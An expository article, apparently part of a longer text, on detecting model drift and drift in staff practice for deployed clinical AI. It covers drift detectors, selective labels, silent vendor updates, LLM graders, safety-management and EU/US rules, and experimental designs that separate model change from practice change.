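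ADWIN then drops the oldest values until no split of the remaining window shows a significant difference. This lets it adapt quickly, but the original level gradually leaves the comparison. If the team dismisses the first alarm as a busy month, the next alarm will be based on the change from a later and higher level.

The meaning of an alarm depends on the values the team feeds into the detector. ADWIN detects data drift when it is given an input, and it can detect concept drift when it is given the model's errors. Calculating those errors requires correct labels.

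### What the inputs cannot show

The distance between input distributions measures change in P(X) but does not directly measure change in P(Y|X). In the pneumonia example, the PSI for shadows on X-rays is 0.11 when a clinic forwards its X-rays and also 0.11 in a bad winter. It is zero when the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia.

A model with fixed weights gives the same scores to the same inputs, so comparing outputs would not help here. Measuring the distance between outputs is more useful for detecting version drift, though an update that replaces one set of errors with another may leave the number of flags unchanged.

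A large distance can also be a poor guide to what went wrong. In the veterans' risk algorithm, the inputs that had shifted the most accounted for little of the loss of precision. Still, P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together, so an alert about inputs is a reason to check the model's accuracy, even though it can't show whether accuracy has fallen.

Concept drift most directly undermines a model's predictions, yet Naveed and colleagues found that only two of 94 sources monitored it. Far more covered service performance, changes in inputs and outputs, and safety. Many others measured accuracy, which can reveal concept drift indirectly once labels arrive.

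### Labels from reviewed cases

Correct labels would fill this gap, but many organizations have them only for cases someone reviewed, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose the hospital stops having radiologists read the X-rays that the pneumonia model classifies as normal. New scanner software then causes the model to flag fewer patients, both with and without pneumonia.

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Before | After |
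|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with pneumonia | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged, without pneumonia | 90 | 54 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 48% |
| Pneumonia cases missed | 20 | 50 |

The radiologists see only the flagged X-rays, so the only accuracy figure they can calculate is the share of flags that are correct. That share has improved slightly, but the hospital now misses two and a half times as many cases as before. The number of flags has fallen from 170 to 104, yet the population stability index (PSI) for this change is only 0.04, which counts as stable under the usual rule of thumb. A simple count of flags would show the change more clearly than the PSI does.

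*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article about UK radiology, notes that once radiologists stop reporting on X-rays the model calls normal, the hospital loses its discrepancy audits, which compare radiologists' reports with the model's. Staff report few incidents involving medical devices, so waiting for them to report harm is unlikely to be enough. The article suggests having radiologists report on a random sample of the X-rays the model calls normal. In the example, a sample of 400 would contain about 10 missed cases before the scanner update and about 22 after it.

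Reviewed cases also can't reliably show the model's accuracy if the hospital treats its staff's corrections as the ground truth, because measured accuracy then rises when radiologists check less carefully. The accuracy test that Guan and colleagues describe raises an alarm only when accuracy falls, so it would not detect weaker review. An alert for unexplained improvements would detect it, unless the model also got worse and the number of corrections stayed the same.

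Naveed and colleagues' review describes labels that arrive late, never arrive, or disappear because someone took corrective action. The last problem affects the ward model because successful treatment prevents the outcome the model predicted. Waiting longer would not supply those labels.

### Normal service, different answers

A language model rented from a vendor widens these gaps because it has no single score to track and its answers can change while the service runs normally. Suppose that after an update, the hospital's report-writing model starts leaving out which side of the chest the radiologist found a shadow on. Every request still succeeds, and the reports still arrive in two seconds and read well. Service metrics would reveal an outage or overloaded servers, but not this omission.

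*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines such failures generally as cases where a system is failing, its measurements look the same as when it works, and no other signal exposes the difference. The failure is structural if none of the available signals could reveal it, and incidental if one could but nobody has set it up. The slow rise in late charting is incidental because the log still contains the original month. The new definition of pneumonia is a structural failure until somebody supplies new labels.

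Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual checks. This figure is a weak guide to how common silent failures are, because the sample is small and leaves out failures that never came to light. Bajaj also included the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not a machine-learning model.

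In an experiment by Pandey that Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the diversity of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its original level. The accuracy measurements were valid, but they did not measure diversity.

Monitoring tools for language models therefore examine the text itself. They may convert answers into numerical vectors and measure how much the vectors have changed, or have another language model grade each answer. A grader told to check for the side of the chest would catch the missing word. But if the model's vendor also supplies the grader, an update can change both. The hospital can guard against this by keeping a set of old reports that people have graded and checking that the grader's scores still match theirs.

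There is little evidence that monitoring tools work in practice. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. The lack of evaluation was especially clear for generative AI, where much of the material came from vendors.

### How many organizations monitor their models

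The broadest recent figures come from a US government survey of hospitals, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most models. Another 18% did not know, leaving only about 3% that said they did neither.

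These figures probably make monitoring look more thorough than it is. The survey combined evaluation with monitoring, so a hospital that had checked a model once could answer yes. About half of the invited hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to allow for differences between hospitals that responded and those that didn't.

Interviews suggest that many monitoring checks are basic. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 study, found that most institutions monitored their models ad hoc. One clinical informaticist recalled that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything, and that their first rule was to "just check it once a year at least". *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 radiology study, likewise describes reliance on informal user feedback, retrospective audits and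 reports of harm.

Outside healthcare, Naveed and colleagues' survey of 91 practitioners found that 77% monitored their machine-learning systems. These practitioners most often tracked model performance, response times, use of computing resources and drift, and relied heavily on fixed thresholds. They gave much less attention to fairness and privacy. The researchers recruited participants through social media and a paid survey site, and over a third lived in Pakistan, so the percentage may not hold across the industry. Their paper cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production had no monitoring. Both results could be correct, since someone who monitors one important model may leave several others unmonitored.

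About three-quarters of the practitioners who monitored their systems had encountered problems in production, compared with about half of those who did not monitor them. Monitoring may have revealed problems that the others missed, or people may have started monitoring because they had encountered problems. For about 40% of participants, finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week, a figure that excludes problems nobody noticed.

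None of these surveys shows how many organizations measure what their staff do with a model's output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closer to this question in three workshops in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the workshop discussions with a review of 87 papers. Participants reported trouble setting baselines, choosing thresholds, getting correct labels and detecting drift, steps the hospital's pipeline also depends on.

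"Human factors", NIST's category for how people interact with a system, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it. One participant said that the feedback loop between people and AI systems was something "we're not thinking about enough". Another asked how to document "interpretive drift", changes in users' behavior that result from using these systems. Because the comments are anonymous and come from notes, they show that some experts worry about the problem but can't establish how common it is.

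Participants also thought organizations should do more with the usage data their systems already collect. For example, the hospital's image viewer may record whether a radiologist opens the model's score before the image. If the share of cases in which radiologists opened the score first rose from 10% to 80% over two years, every signal that the ward and the X-ray department monitor could stay within its limits, because none of them uses the viewer's log.

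## What safety management misses

The hospital's safety management, which includes hazard analysis, written procedures, change approval, audits and incident reporting, is responsible for checking that radiologists still read the image first. Each of these depends on assumptions about the model, usually that it behaves as it did when the committee approved it. Hardly any research examines how often safety management misses both drifts at once, so the evidence that it has gaps comes mainly from arithmetic, the texts of safety rules and reports about medical devices.

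In a hazard analysis, a team lists what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would stop it. For a model with an error rate of 2% and reviewers who catch 90% of its errors, the team would expect 20 escaped errors in 10,000 cases. The error rate and the catch rate both come from a trial, and either can change afterward. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the US safety rule in the eCFR for plants that handle dangerous chemicals, requires employers to update and revalidate their hazard analysis at least every five years. A vendor could replace a rented model many times in that period. The rule doesn't apply to hospitals, but its unusual detail makes it a good guide to what a thorough safety system covers.

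### When an update counts as a change

The rule requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last, who has to authorize it and whether staff will need new instructions. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification", so a plant can swap a worn valve for one of the same specification without a review.

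Under the rule's definition, whether a vendor's update is a replacement in kind depends on the specification, even if the model's name stays the same. An advisory appendix to the rule lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, which suggests that an update isn't one. The exception works for valves because engineers know which properties matter, such as material, size and pressure rating, and can write them down. Suppose the hospital's specification for its pneumonia model requires only that it be at least 90% accurate. The vendor's update that raised accuracy from 90% to 93% would meet that specification, so the hospital could accept it without a review. Yet escaped errors would rise from 24 to 42 per 1,000 X-rays, because the new errors are on images where radiologists have learned to trust the model.

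A better specification would include a fixed set of X-rays on which a new version must not make new errors. Ordinary retraining tends to introduce some, so nearly every update would fail this test and need a review. That is probably the right result, though a busy committee may not welcome the reviews.

Even a strict specification doesn't help if nobody at the hospital knows about the update. At a chemical plant, someone has to order and fit a new valve, and can ask for a review first. But a vendor changes a rented model on its own computers, and the hospital may find out afterward or never. The appendix advises employers to set up ways to detect changes as well as approve them, and a hospital that rents a model needs detection more than a plant that buys valves does.

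Changes in practice raise the same difficulty. The rule covers changes to procedures, but a radiologist who starts opening the score first has not proposed a change. A deliberate decision is easier to catch. If the head of department's January decision that only serious disagreements needed a second reading had been reviewed, the reviewers would have asked when the arrangement would end. According to the appendix, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. Without an end date, a measure for a short-staffed month can easily become normal practice.

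### Audits of a procedure that people follow

A procedure audit compares the work with the written procedure. Suppose the hospital's procedure requires a second radiologist to read every X-ray from a portable scanner, because the old model made most of its errors on those images. After the vendor's update, the model makes most of its errors on ordinary images instead.

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Old model | Updated model |
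|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 100 | 70 |
| Errors on images that get a second reading | 80 | 20 |
| Share of errors that get a second reading | 80% | 29% |
| Required second readings that took place | 100% | 100% |

The auditor finds perfect compliance both times, although the procedure no longer suits the model. An audit can also count a sensible adaptation as a violation. If radiologists noticed the new errors and moved their second readings to ordinary images, the auditor would tell them to move the readings back.

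The chemical rule requires employers to verify at least every three years that procedures and practices "are adequate and are being followed". An auditor can establish whether people follow a procedure by watching them and reading records. To judge whether the procedure is adequate, the auditor has to know where the current model fails, and neither the procedure nor the compliance records contain that information. A rented model can also change many times between audits. At the pace of deepseek-chat, which had ten documented releases in nineteen months, there would be about 19 releases in three years.

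Employers must also certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate, and review them as often as necessary to keep them consistent with current practice. This keeps manuals up to date, but it can also turn drift into policy. If most radiologists now look at the score first, the quickest way to make the document accurate is to rewrite it. The next audit would then find no problem, just as an inspector would have found none in Alaska Airlines' greasing schedule. The rule guards against this by requiring a separate review of changes to procedures, but this works only if whoever edits the document sees the edit as a change to the work rather than a correction to the text.

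### How long incident reports take to show a change

Staff can report incidents without knowing that the model or the practice has changed. If enough errors go uncaught, some will harm patients, and staff will report the harm, but serious harm is rare.

Suppose a group of hospitals handles 10,000 cases a month, and one escaped error in 100 causes an event that staff must report. Both drifts then occur, and escaped errors rise from 20 to 120 a month, so expected reports rise from 0.2 to 1.2. A single report would not prove that errors had risen, because the group already had one about every five months. In the table, a number of reports stands out if it had less than a 5% chance of occurring at the old rate.

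| Months since the change | Expected reports at the old rate | Expected reports at the new rate | Reports needed to stand out | Chance of at least that many at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 3 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 4 | 93% |

After three months, 300 extra errors have escaped, and the number of reports still has a 30% chance of looking normal. A single hospital with 10,000 cases a year would need three years to reach the same point. Underreporting makes the delay much longer. If staff in the hospital group reported only one event in ten, the reports would have about a 55% chance of standing out after two years. These figures assume that the rise was sudden and that someone knew the old rate. A gradual rise would take longer to notice.

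A period without any reports is weak evidence of safety. If each case has a probability p of causing a reportable event, the chance of no events in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so a rate of up to about 3/n remains plausible, the same rule of thumb as for checks that find no errors. After one month with 10,000 cases and no reports, the hospital group can't rule out a rate of three reportable events a month, which would correspond to 300 escaped errors, 15 times the approved level. To show that the rate was no higher than the original 0.2 a month, the group would need 15 consecutive months without a report. Even if the system worked exactly as approved, the chance of that would be only 5%.

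Counting escaped errors is much faster than waiting for harm. If radiologists carefully reread a random 1,000 of the month's cases, they should find about 12 escaped errors, compared with the two they would have found before.

Studies in Kenya show how far escaped errors and reported harm can diverge. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a review of safety evidence on healthcare AI, describes an evaluation of a language model in 16 primary-care clinics. Reviewers judged that the model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. In a later randomized trial with 9,691 patients, investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the model and found no significant difference in how often treatment failed. Clinicians may have ignored some of the recommendations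 they left in the notes, or the model may have improved before the trial. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm. If half the patients were treated with the model's help, zero events would be compatible with a true rate as high as about one event per 1,600 patients.

### What reports about AI medical devices contain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These events involved 36 devices, about 5% of those in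 the study. The other 95% may have been safe, but people may also have rarely used them or not reported problems.

These reports show that AI devices are sometimes involved in harm, but not how often, because the database doesn't record how many times people used each device. Reports about a device could double in a year because it became less safe, or because three times as many hospitals were using it, in which case it may have become safer.

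The reports are also a poor guide to causes. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reported events, 231 of them labeled as malfunctions. The reports attributed many of these to the user, who in one case had inserted expired test strips. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 broad categories of device problem. One category covers software problems in both ordinary programs and AI systems, so an analyst counting its reports could not tell whether a model had drifted or a program had crashed.

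Linking an event to a change in the model requires knowing which version was running. In one analysis that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates, but the records linking versions to events were incomplete. Suppose a hospital reports a missed pneumonia without giving the version. The manufacturer can't tell whether the error came from last month's update. If the report also omits how the radiologist used the score, nobody can tell whether a normal review would have caught the error.

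### What European and US rules require

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and hiring tools. These systems need a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

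A vendor's update can meet this definition, but a provider can avoid many new assessments by anticipating a broad range of changes in the first one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying language model and significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated such a replacement. Small updates could also add up to a large change without any of them counting as substantial. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider a periodic check of the cumulative effect, but notes that it would add to companies' costs. The paper comes from a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

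Changes in how people use a system fit the definition less well. If radiologists start looking at the score first, the system and its intended purpose don't change, so this probably isn't a substantial modification. Schnurr proposes that official guidance list changes to human oversight as changes that can affect compliance. That would help with a decision to drop second readings, but less with a habit that nobody decided on. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when it listed its planned guidance in a document on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments.

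The Act's monitoring duties come closer to covering both kinds of drift. *Article 72* on the AI Act Service Desk requires providers to collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Deployers may supply the data, but a provider that receives only the model's inputs and outputs would learn nothing about the catch rate. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", but may organize their own staff to carry out the oversight the provider specifies. A hospital could therefore halve radiologists' time per X-ray and still follow the instructions, unless the instructions set a minimum.

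Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not compare current practice with practice two years earlier.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the article as applying to AI in many regulated products since August 2, 2026. For now, providers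 of that AI must monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2, 2027.

Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older model with fixed weights without having to meet these requirements, even as its staff checked the output less and less. Other laws, including the EU's rules on medical devices, would still apply.

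In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make the changes listed in it without a new FDA submission for each one, but it does not cover how hospital staff use the device. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on measuring the performance of AI devices in real use, including how patterns of use affect performance over time. That question concerns how model drift and organizational drift interact, but the request does not require anyone to measure that interaction.

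### Who is responsible for the combined effect

Different people are usually responsible for the two drifts. A data team watches the model, safety staff and department heads watch the work, and the vendor knows what it has changed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a framework that assigns indicators and accountable people to each stage between a model's weaknesses and harm to a patient. The model's owner or developer and the organization using it are responsible for its behavior, while the workflow's owner and clinical leaders are responsible for how people respond to it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe these controls as testable safeguards, not a validated standard.

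Separate limits can permit a combination that nobody approved, even when responsibility for each is clear. Suppose the data team must raise an alarm if the model's error rate exceeds 3%, and the head of radiology must do so if the catch rate falls below 60%. The committee chose each limit assuming that the other figure would stay at its approved level.

If both figures reach their limits, 120 errors escape per 10,000 cases instead of the 20 expected at approval, yet neither the data team nor the head of radiology has anything to report. The committee could set a limit on escaped errors instead, but someone would then have to combine the two figures or measure escaped errors directly.

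The timing of reviews can cause a similar gap. In Sebin and Karaman Sebin's framework, a new model version prompts a check of the model, and a change in workflow prompts a check of how people use it. But a new version does not explicitly prompt a check of the workflow. Under this framework, after the update to the pneumonia model, the data team would have confirmed that accuracy had risen, but nobody would have had to check whether radiologists were catching the new errors.

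The division between vendors and their customers can also hide drift. Schnurr finds no direct duty in the AI Act for a company to tell the original provider when it modifies that provider's system, and notes that a provider with many customers may have little idea how they use its system. In one hypothetical case, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose AI assistant. Human resources staff use it to summarize applicants' CVs, then some start using it to compare candidates. The company may have drifted into a high-risk use without anyone deciding to, and the vendor may never find out.

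Schnurr gives a hypothetical example of a hospital that uses four systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but it also changes the risk scores that the second system receives. The second system may then work less well, even though its vendor has changed nothing and the update probably isn't a substantial modification. Each vendor can therefore truthfully report that its own product is in order.

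Safety engineers could reply that mature safety systems already treat software and people together, and the chemical rule supports them. Hazard analyses must address human factors. Under the rule's appendix, the people who conduct them should know how staff actually do the work, and employers should evaluate whether even a subtle mechanical change, such as replacing a steel valve with a brass one, requires a change in operating practices. Employers must train the affected workers before the changed process starts. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, adds that a 2009 memorandum from the US workplace safety regulator extends change reviews to some staffing changes and budget revisions. Its author bets that fewer than one in ten safety and human resources professionals have read the memorandum.

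The reply is right that hospitals don't need a new discipline to manage the two drifts together. It is less convincing about changes that nobody announces or decides on, because a review needs a trigger. NASA and Alaska Airlines also had formal safety systems, and their staff followed many of the required steps while the work drifted. A hospital can still borrow the chemical rule's most useful idea, that a technical change is a reason to look at how staff work. Whenever the hospital detected a new model version, it would remeasure both the catch rate and the model's accuracy.

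## How to tell model change from practice change

Suppose escaped errors at the hospital have risen, and the image viewer's log shows that radiologists now open the score first. The hospital still can't tell how much of the rise came from the radiologists, because the model or the patients may have changed in the same months. The same problem left the study of 400 code reviewers unresolved. An experiment can separate these causes by holding one fixed while another varies. Researchers have tried most such experiments one at a time, on models or in simulations, so there is little direct evidence on using them together.

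| Test | What stays fixed | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Run stored cases through the current model | The cases | Change in the model |
| Run an archived model on current cases | The model | Change in the data |
| Give reviewers cases with known errors | The errors | Change in review |
| Hide the score for a random group of patients | Staff have no score to act on | Outcomes without the model's influence |

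### Replaying stored cases

For a replay, the hospital needs the exact inputs the model received, along with its original answers and settings. Inputs copied later from patients' records are unsuitable because late entries will have filled gaps that existed when the model ran. In the audit of GPT-4.1, Facchini saved every prompt in 2025 and used a digital fingerprint to confirm that the 2026 prompts matched byte for byte. This ruled out the prompts as the cause of any difference in the answers, but it didn't rule out ordinary variation.

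Language models choose words partly at random, and the probabilities of those words also fluctuate. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a vendor processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, often on different hardware, which slightly changes the probabilities. They therefore use a permutation test. The analyst pools the results from both dates, shuffles them into two random groups many times, and counts how often the groups differ by more than the original results from the two dates did. If that rarely happens, the model has probably changed.

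The comparison should also include runs from different days. When Facchini repeated the audit after five weeks, three of the nine effects had changed by at least half as much as they had over the previous year. For those three, ordinary variation could explain the yearly change.

Some differences are too large for that explanation. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on one GPT-4o snapshot in which a measure called coupling averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers checked the procedure and the model's name and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros, and a replay can't show whether the model changed or only a filter or system prompt.

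A simpler statistic works for models that make decisions. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose measuring the share of stored requests for which two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or escalating to a person. If an update removes 50 of the pneumonia model's flags and adds 50 others, the total stays the same, but this measure counts 100 changes. It would miss a new version's report that names the wrong side of the chest, because both versions still give an answer. Stored cases also can't reveal failures on new kinds of images, so Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on fresh cases as well.

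### Testing an update before using it

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that organizations require such tests before adopting an update. The organization first writes a "production contract" of measurable requirements. It then groups test prompts by risk and checks each group's results against the contract separately, so that an improvement in one area doesn't hide a decline in another. In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every data file correctly and produce no security violations. If any group fails, a "compatibility gate" blocks the update until someone reviews it.

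The researchers tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed stable, but tasks requiring structured data often went wrong. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra information. Some prompts passed in one run and failed in the next. The researchers had also set their thresholds by intuition.

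Most of these comparisons were between models with different names. The only sign of a silent change was a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, which could easily have been chance. A gate works only if the organization can refuse the update. When a vendor changes a model without changing its name, the hospital can only run the tests on a schedule and switch to a fallback if the model fails.

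Zhang and Yang (2026) provide stronger measurements in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which studies models that score research proposals. They distinguish three changes that call for different repairs: all the scores can move up or down, the order of the proposals can change, or the model can lose its ability to tell proposals apart. After an update, Mistral Small still wrote specific comments about each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score, which an average score would not have revealed.

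Their proposed test takes about 200 requests and applies three rules in order:

1. If more than half the cases receive the same score, or the scores barely separate good cases from flawed ones, do not use the new version.
2. If the two versions rank cases less consistently than repeated runs of either version do, rescore the cases or keep the old version.
3. If more than 10% of cases cross the decision threshold, recalibrate the scores.

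Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing results from three updates, then applied them to two new pairs of models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the 48 test cases crossed the threshold, so the test indicated that recalibration was needed. A larger check confirmed the shift but put the figure at 33%, so the small test had greatly understated its size. Recalibration reduced the figure to 19%.

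When one language model grades another, the grader can change too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests a safeguard in which the grader regularly rescores cases that people have already graded. The monitored system can't affect those cases, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced the grader with another version, the method correctly identified the grader as the source of the change in all 60 runs. With a stricter grading prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

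Li also tested a common shortcut, running an ordinary significance test after every new result. It raised false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, because each repeated test is another chance for a false alarm. The hospital should therefore fix its test dates in advance or use a method designed for continuous checking. If the grader and the system both raise alarms at about the same time, Li's own method attributes the change to the grader, so it can miss a real decline in the system.

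### Running the old model on new cases

The hospital can isolate a change in the data by running an archived copy of its model on current cases and comparing the error rate with the one at approval. This requires the old weights and software, and correctly labeled new cases. A hospital that rents its model usually has no copy, so it can't run the test once the vendor retires the version.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a fixed model's change in performance into two parts:

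change in average loss = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new inputs. Z₀ and Z₁ are the expected loss for a given input under the old and new relations between inputs and correct answers. The part in parentheses is the effect of the change in inputs, and the rest is the effect of the change in how inputs relate to correct answers.

If the pneumonia model's loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, its average loss is its error rate. If the model flags every shadow, this rate rises from 11% to 13% in a bad winter, the net result of two larger changes. The increase in shadows alone would have raised it to 18%, because about half the flags used to be wrong. But a larger share of flagged patients now have pneumonia, which lowers the rate by 5 points.

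*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) applies similar logic to credit models. It tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains a model's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to the model degrading. An unexplained remainder is weak evidence for any particular cause, since a change in record-keeping could also produce it. The archived model also can't distinguish sicker patients from later charting by nurses, because both change its inputs.

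### Giving reviewers known errors

The hospital can measure the catch rate by adding X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and wrong model answers to the radiologists' normal queue. Someone must keep a list of these cases and remove them before they affect a patient's care. The best test errors are probably real mistakes the model has made, since invented ones may look artificial.

The mix of errors also has to stay the same between tests. Before the vendor's update, 80% of the pneumonia model's errors were on portable images, and radiologists caught 76% of all its errors. After the update, they would still catch 76% of a set of planted errors with the same mix, which would show that the radiologists had not changed. The hospital also needs a second set that matches the new model's errors, because the catch rate on that set, 40%, is the one that now matters for patients.

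Reviewers may find planted errors more easily than real ones. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) compared the two in a software project whose written instructions had become partly outdated. A single check by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of the planted errors on average, but only 50% of the 47 real ones. For the other two models tested, the gap was about 40 percentage points. Detection also varied with the kind of error, and checks missed two-thirds of planted mistakes about what a program did.

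These reviewers were language models, so the gap for radiologists could be larger or smaller. Radiologists may also examine a case more carefully if they recognize it as a test. A fall in the catch rate on planted cases is therefore more informative than the rate's absolute level, as long as the cases don't become easier or harder to recognize.

### Hiding the score from a random group

Planted errors suit the pneumonia model but not the ward model, because acting on the ward model's score changes the outcome it predicts. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a holdout set, a part of the population whose care the score does not guide. The holdout set was designed to give clean data for updating a model, but it can also help tell model change from practice change.

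On the ward, the software would calculate every patient's score but hide the scores for a random group of patients. The table shows how many patients with scores above the alert threshold deteriorate.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% | 20% |
| Staff treat only half of flagged patients | 40% | 30% |
| Flagged patients are sicker, staff treat all of them | 60% | 30% |

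Without the holdout, the last two rows would look identical. Even with it, the hospital needs treatment records to tell whether staff treated fewer patients or the treatment became less effective. If nurses have learned from earlier alerts which patients to watch, they may also help similar patients whose scores are hidden. The holdout then measures outcomes without a displayed score, which may differ from outcomes in a hospital that never had the model.

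Such a trial leaves some patients without useful help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between deterioration rates of 40% and 20%, the hospital would need about 80 flagged patients in each group. About 16 more patients in the hidden group would deteriorate than if staff had treated them. The trial is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the model helps. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat the size of the holdout as a trade-off, because a larger one improves the next model but leaves more people without guidance from the current one. They demonstrate their calculations on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

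### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, go further by randomizing the predictions themselves. Their method, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), needs a set of cases, two possible predictions and a yes-or-no outcome:

1. Assign each case one of the predictions by a virtual coin toss, regardless of its features.
2. Let people act on the predictions, and record the outcomes.
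3. Use a chi-squared test to check whether outcomes differ between the two groups.

The coin toss is necessary because a real model gives high scores to sicker patients, whose outcomes would differ even if nobody read the scores. An organization can run the test before it has trained a model. The estimated number of cases in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where α₀ and α₁ are the shares of cases with the outcome under each prediction, and 3.84 corresponds to a 5% significance level. If 40% of patients deteriorate after a low-risk prediction and 20% after a high-risk one, N is about 40. For 22% and 20%, it is about 3,200. These figures are too low for planning, because the formula puts the expected result exactly at the significance threshold. The test would then detect the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance requires roughly twice as many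 cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that are too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability".

They also applied OPAB to data from a Japanese online clothing store that had placed recommended items at random on the left, center or right of a page. Placement affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but the test found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 cases. Position on the page was a stand-in for a prediction, so the result shows that the test can find a small effect in real data, but not that a model changed the outcomes it predicted.

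OPAB assumes that predictions have a similar effect on everyone. If a high-risk label helps some patients and harms others equally, the average outcomes match and the test detects no effect. OPAB also requires reliable outcomes that arrive soon enough to use. In a hospital, the main objection is ethical, because a randomly assigned low-risk label could lead staff to neglect a patient in danger.

Predictions can also change which cases arrive next. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a triage system that affects when patients come to a hospital. They call such changes endogenous, and changes like an aging population exogenous. An ordinary drift detector can detect both kinds of change but can't distinguish between them.

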